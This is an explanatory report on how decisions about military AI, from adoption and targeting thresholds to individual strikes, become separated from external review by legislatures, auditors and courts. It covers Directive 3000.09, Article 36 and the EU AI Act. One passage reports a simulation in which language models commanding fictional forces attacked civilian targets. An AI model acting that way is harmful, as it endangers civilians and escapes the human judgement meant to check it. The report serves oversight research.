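# How military AI decisions are separated from external review

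## What external review of a military AI decision requires

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to search drone footage, summarise intelligence, plan operations and propose targets. Most of these tools are decision-support systems, software that ranks, recommends or summarises for a human who formally decides. A smaller group are autonomous weapon systems, which can select and engage targets without further human intervention once someone has activated them. People decide whether to buy either kind of system, how to configure it and how far to rely on it. Democracies give legislatures, courts, auditors, regulators and the public some power to examine those decisions.

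In an external review, a body outside the military chain of command examines a decision and has the power to question, publish, correct or sanction. This includes a congressional committee demanding a strike report, but not a general rereading the same report from a subordinate, which is supervision.

### Four decisions behind one strike

A strike that involves AI can rest on four separate decisions, often made months apart by different people. One is the decision to adopt the system. In mid-2025, the Pentagon's AI office signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic (Sullivan, 2026, *Military AI as 'Abnormal' Technology*). In May 2026, the Pentagon announced further agreements for AI on its classified networks, partly to "augment warfighter decision-making", according to a letter from the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026).

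Someone also sets how confident the software must be before it flags a building, which data it may draw on, and which tasks the contract allows. These thresholds and permissions can determine who gets hit, even when they look like engineering details. Permissions became a public matter in February 2026, when Anthropic objected to the Pentagon's rejection of safeguards the company had proposed for its contract. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk and contracted with OpenAI instead (Just Security, *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI*, 2026).

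A commander or ministry approves a class of uses, such as letting targeting staff work from machine-generated lists throughout a campaign. Sullivan, a law professor at West Point, writes that the Israeli military went from identifying 50 targets a year in Gaza to 100 a day with the AI tools Lavender and Habsora. Under the law of war, each strike is judged separately on whether its expected civilian harm is excessive for the military advantage, so every strike can pass while the total harm rises. A reviewer who looks only at single strikes will miss the decision to approve the class of uses, which raised the total.

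Last, external review requires someone to act on one output. Jacobs, Ansari and Crow (2026), three Democrats in the US House, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth on 12 March about a strike on a girls' school in Iran that had reportedly killed at least 175 civilians. They cited a *New York Times* report that a preliminary US investigation had traced the strike to outdated targeting data. More than 120 House Democrats joined them in asking what role AI had in selecting targets and at what point a human reviewed its work (letter quoted in Asia Times, 2026).

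Hegseth has told senators that "humans make decisions" and that AI makes no lethal ones, ABC 17 News reported. Taken at face value, his statement covers the final decision but leaves open who chose the threshold and who approved the use of machine-generated lists.

### Who can review, and what they can compel

Legislative committees have the widest reach. Every standing committee of the US Congress can issue a subpoena, a binding demand for documents or testimony, and most House committees let the chair do so alone, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight Manual* (2026). Congress can refer an official who defies a subpoena for prosecution, but the Justice Department, which is part of the executive branch, decides whether to prosecute. When the official refuses at the sitting President's direction, the Congressional Research Service sees no credible threat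 of prosecution at present. A committee can sue instead, but the lawsuit can outlast the two-year Congress that filed it. Committees get much of what they obtain by bargaining, since Congress also controls the Defense Department's money and the Senate confirms its senior officials.

A member of Congress acting without a committee can compel almost nothing. The March letter was a request, and so was a September 2026 letter from Senators Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, described in IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026). The senators cited public reports that an AI targeting platform had relied on outdated geographical data in the strike at Minab, the town where the school stood, and that false AI-generated intelligence was behind an aborted interdiction operation. Each is the senior Democrat on a panel that oversees or funds defence or intelligence, but none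 is a chair. One federal statute requires agencies to answer requests from any five members of the Senate's homeland security committee or any seven of the House's oversight committee, but the courts have not settled whether those members can enforce it. Since 2023 the House has also required the committee's chair to be one of the seven.

The national auditor in the United States is the Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress under the Comptroller General. The U.S. Code section *Availability of information and inspection of records* sets out its powers. If an agency withholds a record, the Comptroller General can demand it in writing, wait 20 days, report the refusal to the President and Congress, wait another 20 days and then sue. The Comptroller General can also subpoena a private company for records that a law or agreement already entitles the office to see.

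Neither the lawsuit nor the subpoena can be used in three cases: the President has designated the activity as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence; another statute specifically protects the record; or the President or the budget director certifies that the record falls under certain exemptions in the public-records law and that its release could substantially impair government operations. A secrecy marking alone is not an exception.

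Unlike committees, courts can order the release of a record, award damages or hold an official in contempt. But they cannot open an inquiry until someone with a recognised legal claim sues, and even then judges tend to defer. Deeks (2020), in *Secrecy Surrogates*, attributes this deference to judges' doubts about their competence to assess secret programmes.

Civilian regulators, such as data-protection authorities, can typically demand documents, carry out inspections and issue fines, but only where their statute covers the armed forces, and many do not. International bodies depend even more on consent. The International Criminal Court can issue arrest warrants but needs states to carry them out, and United Nations human rights experts can ask questions and publish findings. A foreign ally has no legal authority over another country's military, but it may be able to attach conditions to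 something that military needs, such as intelligence.

Journalists, campaigners and citizens can request records and sue if an agency refuses, but in the United States the Freedom of Information Act does not apply to contractors. When they cannot get records, they investigate from outside and publish their findings, as Human Rights Watch (2026) did with Israel's automated tools in Gaza. They can cause embarrassment and sometimes prompt a committee to use powers that they themselves lack.

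The Pentagon's inspector general works inside the department but can subpoena documents, has a right of access to the department's records, and reports to Congress as well as to the Secretary. The office cannot order corrections, and the Secretary may halt an audit or investigation to preserve national security interests, generally with notice to Congress. Officials can also deny access without a formal halt. After the inspector general reported in May 2026 on the Pentagon's plan for reducing civilian harm, the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) highlighted a finding that officials had kept investigators out of an implementation meeting and withheld the tools that track progress. House Oversight Democrats (2025) had already demanded documents about Hegseth's overhaul of the inspector general's office.

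Military lawyers are entirely internal reviewers, because they advise within the chain of command and the commander decides. They advise on whether a target or a weapon is lawful, often before anyone else could object, and they can still matter more than any court.

### What a reviewer needs

Four things link a military AI decision to its external reviewer: notice that someone made the decision, authority over it, evidence and reasons, and time to act. The reviewer needs all four, so the power to compel is not enough by itself.

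An invented case shows how each can fail. An army uses software that scores buildings from 0 to 100 for likely military use and proposes a strike on any building above 90. A major who wants more targets lowers the threshold to 70, and the weekly list grows from 40 buildings to 200. Some weeks later, an officer approves a strike on a building that scored 74 but was in fact a clinic. A legislative committee asks why the clinic was targeted.

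If nobody outside the unit knows that the threshold changed, the committee will question the officer who approved the strike, find that the officer followed procedure, and stop there. If a few members hear of the change but the chair will not issue a subpoena, they can only request information by letter. If the chair does issue one, but the software has overwritten its old settings and the major recorded no reason for the change, the committee will learn that the threshold was 70 but not why. If the complete file arrives two years later, after the campaign is over, the committee can still publish its findings and the army may still discipline the major, but the delay does more harm to correction because it is too late to spare the next clinic on the list.

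Notice is the easiest of the four requirements to overlook, because reviewers who lack it have no way of knowing that they do. In *Deep Secrecy*, the legal scholar David Pozen calls a secret shallow when the public knows what kind of thing officials are withholding, and deep when a small group of similar officials conceals even the fact that there is something to conceal. A blacked-out paragraph about targeting software is a shallow secret, so a litigant can contest it. An unrecorded change of threshold is a deep secret, and a litigant would not know there was anything to contest.

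A reviewer needs the reasons for a decision as well as evidence of how it was made. A log may show what the software proposed and when the officer clicked, but not why anyone thought the proposal was sound. Deeks explains in *Secret Reason-Giving* that in ordinary government, public reasons let the people affected assess a rule and higher courts assess a judgment, and can also improve decisions and deter abuse. When national security officials give each other reasons in secret, those reasons may well improve the decision, but they do not help a reviewer who cannot read them.

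The time available to review a single strike is shrinking. At a hearing in Washington in September 2026, critics warned that AI targeting may produce results faster than the humans responsible can authenticate them (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). If the officer in the room cannot keep up, an outside committee can't either. Outside review of single outputs will nearly always come afterwards, so the three earlier and slower decisions are a better place to intervene.

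### The double black box

*The Double Black Box*, a 2025 book by University of Virginia law professor Ashley Deeks, is the best-known account of why AI makes external review harder. Deeks was deputy legal adviser to the National Security Council in 2021 and 2022, according to the Miller Center's page on the book. The first black box is national security decision-making, which official secrecy hides from outsiders. The second is AI, because users and even programmers often cannot explain how a system reached its recommendation.

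Deeks's argument builds on the earlier idea of "secrecy surrogates", those with access to classified programmes who must check the executive because the public cannot. The traditional surrogates are congressional committees, federal courts, and leakers and whistleblowers. Deeks sees weaknesses in all of them. Committees often lack the incentive or the experience, leakers break the law and can do real harm, and whistleblowers risk retaliation even when they follow the statutory route. She adds technology companies, state and local governments, and foreign allies, which the executive lets into some secrets because it needs their help. They can object without telling the public anything, but they have influence only while the executive needs them.

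AI weakens the surrogates in several ways. In the Miller Center's *Losing public law values*, an excerpt from the book, Deeks writes that government lawyers will struggle to trace the data behind an algorithm, especially when a contractor trained it, which makes it hard to tell whether someone obtained the data unlawfully. They also cannot question a model about what influenced a decision, as they could a human policymaker. Power shifts to the engineers who choose what the system should prioritise, whether or not they have training in law or policy. When something goes wrong, any of several developers, trainers and users may be responsible, and in this field outsiders often cannot tell even which agency acted. Deeks calls the result "double unaccountability".

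The "double black box" metaphor can hide a difference between secrecy and opacity. Secrecy keeps existing evidence from people who lack access, but a cleared reviewer can see it. Opacity may mean that nobody, cleared or not, can explain why the software gave building X a score of 74. Opacity mostly affects the review of individual outputs. People decide to buy the system, set the threshold at 70 and approve machine-generated lists, and those decisions can leave contracts, test results and memos that an auditor could read. At a 2025 panel, covered in the student newspaper Virginia Law Weekly's *Panel Discusses Professor Deeks's New Book, The Double Black Box*, Martin Lederman of Georgetown asked whether AI, if generally accurate, is different in kind from the secret techniques that intelligence agencies already use. For those three human decisions, the difference is probably small. Lederman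 was more worried about people. He thought that intelligence staff now keep their jobs by telling the President what he wants to hear, and that this disables the government's lawyers as an internal check.

Deeks wants Congress to pass a framework statute for high-risk national security AI, with reports and notifications like those the executive already owes for covert action and the use of force. Faiza Patel, who co-directs the liberty and national security programme at the Brennan Center, agrees with Deeks about the problem but doubts some of the proposed solutions. In *Peering into the 'Double Black Box' of National Security and AI*, Patel (2025) objects that such schemes presume "a discrete set of identifiable actions". A covert operation has a beginning, but software that supports a battlefield command may run around the clock. Congress would have to say which of the software's results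 require a notice. Patel also asks whether legislators and their staff could evaluate the information they received.

The objection is a good one against notification of outputs, but it is weaker against notification of the other three decisions, which are discrete and fairly few.

Deeks also calls for "radical transparency" about how the military intends to use AI. Given the agencies' habits, Patel expects boilerplate and would prefer specific disclosures. She cites the secret court that authorises foreign intelligence surveillance as a precedent. Congress required officials to review the court's important opinions for declassification, and the public learned a good deal from the redacted versions about programmes that had long been hidden. Patel also criticises Deeks for not assessing the rules the executive has written for itself. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, for example,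 requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" but does not specify what is appropriate or who decides.

Patel and Deeks differed most sharply over technology companies. Patel thought companies eager to sell AI to agencies were unlikely to restrain them, and by the 2025 panel Deeks had also grown more pessimistic. In its dispute with the Pentagon a few months later, Anthropic did resist, despite some harm to itself, which is surprising given Patel's account of companies' incentives. Yet the Pentagon found another supplier, and Sullivan notes that US forces reportedly used Anthropic's model in opening operations against Iran less than 24 hours after the company was labelled a security risk. The refusal had little visible effect on how the military used AI, but outsiders learned from it that the permissions were in dispute, which they would otherwise have had trouble finding out.

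### Why armed forces limit review

Much military secrecy is justified. Publishing how an agency learned of a target can expose the informant or the intercepted channel. An operation that depends on surprise fails if the enemy reads about it first. Similarly, an enemy who knows what an AI model looks for can avoid showing it. The US executive order on classification covers all of these cases. Under it, officials may classify information about military plans, weapons systems, intelligence sources and methods, and the vulnerabilities of national security systems, among other subjects.

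Speed is a separate argument for limiting external review. A crew facing an incoming missile cannot wait for anyone's approval, which justifies reviewing the decision afterward. The Pentagon's AI Acceleration Strategy makes a broader claim about buying and fielding AI. It treats adoption as a race and ranks the risk of moving too slowly above the risk of imperfect alignment. But buying and fielding take months, which is enough time for an auditor to do useful work.

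These grounds for secrecy also last for different lengths of time. The need for surprise ends with the operation, while a human source may need protection for decades. The grounds mostly concern who may see a record and when, and they are much weaker as reasons for keeping it from a cleared committee or auditor.

Deeks lists four ways officials can misuse secrecy: to hide poor policy choices, to hide incompetence, to hide illegality, and to avoid defending a decision in public. The executive order on classification forbids using it to conceal lawbreaking or prevent embarrassment. But a lack of external review does not prove misuse. In *The Double Black Box*, an essay for Just Security, Deeks stresses that concern about secret programmes does not imply bad intent or incompetence, and that secrecy leads to sloppiness and groupthink even among well-meaning people. A contracting officer may choose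 a fast type of agreement because troops need the software, and an auditor may still lose access. Documents and dates can usually show whether review is still possible, but a claim that someone meant to avoid scrutiny needs separate evidence, such as a memo or a witness.

### Six mechanisms

Six mechanisms account for most of the ways a military AI decision becomes separated from external review. The grouping is a convenient way to sort cases. No statute or court recognises it, and several mechanisms can apply to the same decision.

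A system's stated purpose often settles which rules apply. For example, the House Armed Services Committee wants the Pentagon to extend its autonomous weapons directive to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. A statutory exemption puts defence or national security activity wholly or partly outside a law and the authority of whoever enforces it. The procurement route, or the type of agreement the military uses to buy the system, affects which notices, competitions and audits the purchase triggers. Classification restricts who may see the evidence and for how long. The justification officials give may be too general, or come too late, for anyone to test. Liability rules can end a lawsuit before a judge looks at the facts.

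## Stated purposes: how a system's description decides which rules apply

Before anyone reviews a military AI system, someone has to decide which reviews it needs. That decision usually depends on the system's stated purpose, the official description of what it is for. The office that wants the software writes this description in a requirements document or contract, such as "helps analysts find vehicles in drone footage", and officials compare it with the rules. If the description puts the software outside a rule, whoever enforces that rule has no authority to review the software and may never hear about it, even though nobody has hidden anything.

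Which rules apply depends mostly on four distinctions: weapon or decision support, prototype or operational system, defensive or offensive, and civilian or military. These distinctions suit hardware better than software. A howitzer is a weapon however it is described, but a program that finds trucks in drone footage can be used to count relief convoys one week and to look for missile launchers the next.

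Labelling a system military rather than civilian can exempt it from a whole body of law. The European Union's AI Act, for example, does not apply to systems used exclusively for military purposes. The other three labels matter most within the armed forces' own rules.

### The Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons

Directive 3000.09 is the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons. Ashton Carter, then deputy defence secretary, issued it in 2012 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The latest public text is the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023). Every weapon the directive covers must go through realistic testing and a legal review, and its operators need certified training.

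Some weapons also need a senior review. The under secretaries for policy and for research, together with the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, must approve the weapon before formal development. The vice chairman and the under secretaries for policy and for acquisition must approve it again before fielding (making it available for operational use). All of these officials work for the Pentagon, so the review is internal. But it should produce a file with named approvers, test results and a legal opinion, which a committee or auditor could later demand.

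Officials decide whether a system needs senior review by matching its intended use to a category.

| Description of the system | Senior review? |
|---|---|
| Not a weapon system, or an unarmed platform or cyber capability | No, and the rest of the directive does not apply either |
| Semi-autonomous weapon, intended to engage only targets that an operator has selected | No |
| Autonomous weapon under an operator's supervision that defends a staffed base or crewed vehicle or ship against sudden or massed attack, and fires only at equipment | No |
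| Autonomous weapon under an operator's supervision that defends deployed uncrewed vehicles or vessels, and fires only at equipment | No |
| Autonomous weapon that uses non-lethal force against equipment, without projectiles or explosives | No |
| Any other autonomous weapon | Yes, unless an earlier approval covers it |

The definitions behind these categories do not treat purpose consistently. A weapon counts as autonomous because of what it *can* do, but as semi-autonomous if someone *intends* it to engage only the targets an operator selects, so one drone can meet both definitions. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* gives the example of Anduril's Altius, which can reportedly carry out a whole mission by itself. That capability suggests the drone is autonomous, but according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, an operator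 still makes the final call on each target, which suggests it is semi-autonomous. Commanders need specific approval to change such an operating procedure to get round the senior review, but an outsider would have little chance of noticing if one changed it without approval.

Semi-autonomous weapons may also engage a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not a general class, such as every tank of a certain model. Just Security describes a drone swarm sent after a formation that scatters before the drones arrive. If the swarm finds and attacks the individual tanks, it is unclear whether an operator has still selected them.

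The military service that wants the weapon makes the first judgment about its category. A Pentagon working group can advise on whether a weapon needs senior review, but only when a service asks. The directive requires a written record when officials decide that a weapon falls into an exempt category, once before formal development and again before fielding. An auditor should ask for both records. There is no matching requirement to record why a piece of software is not a weapon system.

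Congress is also less likely to hear about an exemption than about a waiver. The deputy secretary can waive the senior review in urgent cases, and a provision listed in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, requires the congressional defence committees to be notified of any waiver within 30 days. The provision does not require notice of a finding that the weapon never needed the review, because such a finding is not a waiver.

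A Pentagon official confirmed in FedScoop's *Pentagon's autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp* that no part of the department had ever triggered the full review before the 2023 reissue. Perhaps nobody had proposed a weapon that needed it, or perhaps generous descriptions had kept some weapons out of it. Outsiders cannot tell which, because the Pentagon would not discuss the review of any particular weapon, as DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reported that it was still saying little.

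Officials have misdescribed the directive too. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Defense Department official cites it as stating that a human operator "has always been in the loop". The 2023 text does not require this, and it sets out how an autonomous weapon can be approved. An Army colonel made a similar mistake in 2021, and CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* called him "simply wrong". A legislator who believes the official's version has no reason to ask which autonomous weapons have been approved.

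### Defensive systems and prototypes

The defensive exemptions are fairly easy to check because they come with concrete conditions. A supervised gun that shoots down drones attacking a staffed base qualifies. If the same gun moves forward and fires at drone crews, it no longer qualifies, because the exemption covers only firing at equipment, not people.

A defensive label may now bring other advantages. A recent memo from Hegseth was meant to reform the long approval process for buying and fielding counter-drone weapons, according to *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026).

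Calling a weapon a prototype does not exempt it from the senior review. The directive's definition of fielding includes prototypes in operational use, regardless of contract type, and excludes only tests, exercises and experiments. A reviewer told that a weapon was "experimental" should ask whether the experiment took place during a real operation.

Software that is not a weapon lacks even that safeguard. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) describes Thunderforge, a Pentagon prototype that uses language models to draft operational plans and test them in simulated battles. Its first planned users were the US commands for Europe and the Indo-Pacific, whose staffs plan real operations. Because Thunderforge produces plans and does not fire weapons, the directive's definition of fielding probably does not cover it.

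### Why software that proposes targets can fall outside

Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue in *AI Decision Support Systems* that Directive 3000.09 does not extend to software that analyses intelligence, recommends targets or ranks courses of action. The directive's text mostly supports them, though the boundary is odd. The directive covers a semi-autonomous weapon that points out potential targets to its operator, but it covers a separate program that points out the same targets on an analyst's screen only if officials treat that program as part of a weapon system.

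Directive 3000.09 requires covered weapons to have clear interfaces, to use data sources that the relevant staff can audit, and to be tested against an enemy who is trying to fool them. It does not require this of decision-support systems, though other policies may impose some of it.

Decision support is usually left out because a human still chooses. In an example from Rosen and Anderson-Samways, a program gives analysts a ranked list of targets with confidence levels and estimates of civilian harm. An analyst picks one and asks for strike options. When the target prepares to move, the program offers a new option with a larger blast radius, and the officer, the commander and a military lawyer weigh the extra risk. People make every formal decision, but they choose from a list the software has already narrowed. They may never see a building that it ranked too low, or learn why it ranked a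 clinic near the top.

Drinkall makes a more useful distinction, between tools that improve a commander's understanding of the battlefield and tools that suggest what to do. The first group includes the Army's TITAN ground stations, which combine sensor data, and the second includes Thunderforge and the Maven Smart System, a Palantir product used in targeting.

CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* goes further and proposes treating the software that links the steps from finding a target to striking it as a weapon system in its own right. Even if the Pentagon agreed, when a program leaves the final choice to an operator, officials could class it as semi-autonomous, which would still exempt it from senior review. The program would then have to undergo testing and a legal review, but to put it before senior officials, the Pentagon would have to change the exemption as well as the definition.

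### The update due in September 2026

On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026). By early December the Pentagon did not appear to have announced a new version, so it may have missed the deadline or signed a text that it has not released. A 30 November Pentagon memo on a planned Autonomous Warfare Command set deadlines for personnel rules, talks with Congress and the choice of a commander, but Vincent's account of it, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026), does not mention the directive. Outsiders can therefore check a weapon only against the 2023 text, without knowing what changes, if any, have been made to it.

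The memorandum calls for removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and for AI that is reliable and controllable, but it leaves open whether the updated directive should cover decision support. A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth asking how the update would prevent friendly fire caused by autonomous weapons or by decision-support systems' targeting recommendations, and who was responsible for limiting civilian harm from both. He requested answers by 26 June. The memorandum states that it creates no enforceable rights, so nobody can use it to sue if the update is late.

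The memorandum also requires the Pentagon to review the directive every year. Anyone examining an old decision will need the version that was in force when the decision was made, since a system that is exempt under one version may need senior review under the next.

### Legal reviews of new weapons

International law has a similar trigger. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty protecting victims of war, applies when a state studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new "weapon, means or method of warfare". The state must determine whether international law would prohibit using it in some or all circumstances. The treaty binds Britain and most other European countries. The United States and Israel have not joined it, but the Pentagon's own policies require legal reviews. Directive 3000.09 applies this requirement to the purchase or modification of autonomous and semi-autonomous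 weapons.

Each state carries out its own Article 36 reviews, and the treaty does not require it to publish them, so an outsider may struggle even to learn whether a review took place. The state may have concluded that software that proposes targets did not need a review, because the treaty does not define "means or method of warfare". Lawyers usually take "means" to be weapons and the equipment for using them, and "methods" to be the ways forces fight.

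Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to require legal review of decision support because they consider it a means or method of warfare. The main argument is that a target list can affect who dies as much as the missile does, and lawyers who review only the missile will not find a fault in the list.

Drinkall's experiment gives the argument some support. He ran 90 simulated crises in which language models commanded the forces of fictional countries. All three models, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1, attacked civilian targets, but Llama averaged 3.47 such strikes per simulation and Gemini 0.90. These models are now old, and they were giving orders instead of advising a human, so the figures are a poor guide to any system in use today. The gap between the models is more informative, because it suggests that replacing one model with another may greatly change an army's legal risk even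 if its missiles stay the same.

The opposing argument is that a recommendation injures nobody. Commanders have long relied on maps, satellite photographs and staff estimates, which are not reviewed as weapons. If everything that informs an attack counted as a means of warfare, even weather forecasts would need legal review. The missile gets its own legal review, and the commander must still judge each strike.

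This argument is persuasive against a very broad reading of Article 36, but it does not fit software that ranks people or buildings for attack. Unlike a weather forecast, which is equally useful against any target, a ranking applies a rule about what counts as a target, and lawyers can examine that rule before anyone uses it. They can ask which features raise a building's score, how often the software mistakes a clinic for a command post, and whether it does worse in a crowded city. The case for review is strong wherever a tool contains such a rule, but weak for a program that only translates intercepted messages.

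### The surveillance clause in OpenAI's agreement

A contract can also make a limit depend on purpose. On 2 March 2026, after criticism of its new Pentagon agreement, OpenAI released an additional term that bars the Pentagon from "intentionally" using the company's AI for domestic surveillance of Americans. A further sentence says the Pentagon understands this to prohibit "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of Americans, including with personal data from commercial sellers.

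The word "intentionally" reasonably keeps accidents from breaching the contract, such as when an analyst studying a foreign militia comes across an American's phone number. But Laperruque (2026), in *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal With the Department of Defense*, points out that the government generally treats its collection of Americans' data under the relevant executive order as incidental, even when it expects to collect that data. US Special Operations Command once bought location data from a Muslim prayer app with 98 million users. If only 1% of them were American, the military obtained location data on nearly a million Americans, arguably without "deliberate" surveillance of any of them.

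The word "surveillance" is also a problem because, as Laperruque notes, the government has long applied it to collecting data but not to searching data it already holds. The clause mentions the "use" of commercial data, which suggests a wider meaning, but the published terms do not define tracking, surveillance or monitoring. In The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings*, Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, doubted that the Pentagon would count compiling dossiers on private citizens as surveillance. A former Pentagon official called the "intentional" wording a "get out of jail free card".

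Suppose an Army analyst asks the model to use phone data the Army has bought to map the movements of everyone who used a certain border crossing. The question, data and map would be the same however the written order described the task. But if the order calls it research on a foreign smuggling ring, the Americans on the map are incidental, and if it calls it a study of who lives near the crossing, the Army is deliberately monitoring them. A reviewer looking for a breach would have to establish what the analyst's office intended, and the main evidence would be a description that office wrote.

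A rule against searching for Americans' data without a court order would be easier to enforce, because a reviewer could check compliance in the search log. OpenAI's other new restriction is closer to that kind of rule. The company said that Pentagon intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency could not use its services without a change to the contract. A reviewer can establish who has an account more easily than why someone ran a search, although Laperruque asks whether an intelligence agency could get another military unit to run the search for it. Carson doubted that the restriction was in the contract, and The Intercept could not check because neither side had released the full text.

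### One tool under three descriptions

The reviews a system needs can change with its description. Suppose an army buys software that recognises vehicles in drone footage, and the contract describes it as a tool for finding stranded drivers after floods. The drones are unarmed and the software is not a weapon, so under US rules it needs no weapons review and Directive 3000.09 does not apply. The army's usual purchasing, computer security and privacy checks still apply.

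A year later, an intelligence unit retrains the software to recognise mobile missile launchers. Analysts check what it finds and send a list to the officers who plan strikes. The software's new description is "decision support for intelligence analysis". The directive still does not apply if officials regard the software as separate from the weapons. In a country bound by Article 36, the need for a legal review depends on how the government reads "means or method of warfare". The software now helps to decide what the army attacks, but this change may not have triggered any new review.

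In the third year, engineers install the software on an armed drone. If an operator picks out one launcher and the software only keeps the drone pointed at it, the drone is a semi-autonomous weapon, which needs testing and a legal review but no senior review. If the drone flies to an area and attacks any launcher it finds, it is an autonomous weapon and also needs senior review, unless it qualifies for an exemption or the deputy secretary grants a waiver.

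Formal review changed most in the third year, but the biggest change for people on the ground may have come in the second, when the list could lead to dozens of strikes a week.

### Signs that a description no longer fits

Under the directive, a weapon that has already passed senior review needs a new approval if its algorithms, missions, operating environment, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change so substantially that the earlier approval no longer covers them. The rule is sensible, although the directive does not define "substantially". The rule also does not help with software that officials never classed as a weapon. That software has no earlier approval to compare it with, so a reviewer has to look for the change in other records.

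A change in users is often the easiest sign to find that a system may have moved beyond its stated purpose. If a contract was for a logistics office but the accounts and training sessions now belong to a targeting unit, someone should explain why. New data feeds are another sign, since a flood relief program has no obvious need for intercepted phone calls or live video from armed drones. New labels in the training data can be even more revealing, because a relief tool does not need to tell a missile launcher from a lorry.

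The most important sign is that the software's output has started to reach weapons. An auditor can look for a contract change that pays to connect the software to a fire-control system, or for coordinates in a format that a weapon can load directly. Even without a connection, strike files may show that officers copied the software's results into their target lists.

Commercial models can move in this way without anyone building a new product. Drinkall lists a 2024 arrangement that put Anthropic's Claude on a classified cloud to summarise intelligence and support operational decisions. Rosen and Anderson-Samways write that Claude is now reportedly part of the Maven Smart System. A reviewer would learn little about the model's present use from its original description, though none of this shows that anyone avoided a review.

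### Whether purpose keeps review proportionate

There is a good case for sorting systems by purpose. The same image recognition can guide a missile or count boxes in a warehouse, and the warehouse use should not need approval from three senior officials. Buyers also know a system's purpose before they purchase it, but learn what harm it does only later. When the Pentagon reissued the directive in 2023, an article in Lawfare welcomed it for clarifying which systems needed extra scrutiny and for balancing speed with safety.

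The defensive exemptions mostly meet this standard. A crew under missile attack needs a fast response, and a human supervises the weapon, which may fire only at equipment. These conditions lower the risk to people, and an inspector can check them.

The line between weapons and decision support is a much worse guide to what needs review. In the invented example, a drone that follows one launcher chosen by an operator must have a legal review, while software that proposes 200 launchers a week may not need one. If review is supposed to be proportionate to possible harm, the software needs it more. Defenders can reply that a person checks every proposal. That argument depends on careful checks, and reports that Israeli personnel spent less than a minute on each target generated by Lavender suggest that checks can be cursory.

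The people who write the descriptions also have an interest in the result. An office under pressure to deliver software quickly has reason to prefer the category with fewer reviews. Just Security warns that contractors will often describe their products in whatever terms win the contract.

Sorting systems by what they can do would remove this problem but create a bigger one. Almost any current language model can rank a list of buildings, so a rule based on capability would send the Pentagon's office chatbots to senior review along with its targeting software. Purpose is a reasonable way to decide which systems to review before purchase, but for software whose use can change quickly, someone also has to check how it is used afterwards.

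## Statutory exemptions for defence and national security

Technology laws can exempt defence or national security in three ways: through blanket exclusions, waivers and self-judged exemptions.

Under a blanket exclusion, the law does not apply to military activity, so civilian regulators have no authority under it and courts cannot hear claims that depend on it. No official has to sign an exemption or give a reason for it, so there may be no record to request.

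A waiver suspends a requirement that would otherwise apply. An official has to decide to grant it, and that decision usually leaves a record. When the Pentagon waives the senior review of an autonomous weapon, it must give Congress a description of the weapon, the reasons for the waiver and its expected duration, according to AGORA. Some of this may be in a classified annex, but the congressional committees still know which review was waived and can ask why.

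A self-judged exemption applies once the executive decides that a system meets a legal test, such as being critical to a military mission. The regulator then loses authority over the system and may never learn of the decision. A court can sometimes correct a wrong decision, but only if someone with a legal claim finds out about it.

Britain's Data Protection Act 2018 allows some outside review of national security exemptions. A minister can certify that national security requires an exemption from the Act, and the certificate is conclusive evidence of this. But the minister must send a copy to the data-protection regulator, which publishes a record of it. A person directly affected can also ask a tribunal to quash the certificate if the minister had no reasonable grounds for issuing it.

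### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, puts its heaviest duties on high-risk systems, such as software that helps police judge whether evidence is reliable. Their makers must document how the systems work, build in record-keeping and answer to a national authority that can demand the files and order a system off the market.

Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*, excludes AI systems "where and in so far" as they are sold, deployed or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exclusion applies "with or without modification", so the Act does not cover an army's use of an ordinary commercial model to plan an operation. It also applies to any type of organisation, so it exempts a contractor that analyses drone footage for a defence ministry as well as the ministry itself.

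The word "exclusively" narrows the exclusion, though less than it may seem to. A single civilian use does not bring everything an army does with a system under the Act, because the exclusion follows each use. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 24*, the passage of the Act's preamble that explains the exclusion, leads to these results:

| What happens to the system | Does the Act apply? |
|---|---|
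| A company sells it only to armies, which use it only for military purposes | No |
| A company sells it for both military and police use | Yes to the product and the police's use, no to the army's use |
| A company sells it for civilian use and an army adopts it for military purposes | Yes to the civilian product, no to the army's use |
| An army lends its own system to the police or a relief agency, even temporarily | Yes to the borrower's use, and the borrower must make sure the system complies |

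The recital's opening sentence leaves out "exclusively", which might suggest a wider exclusion. Under the EU courts' case law, however, a recital can help interpret an article but cannot override it.

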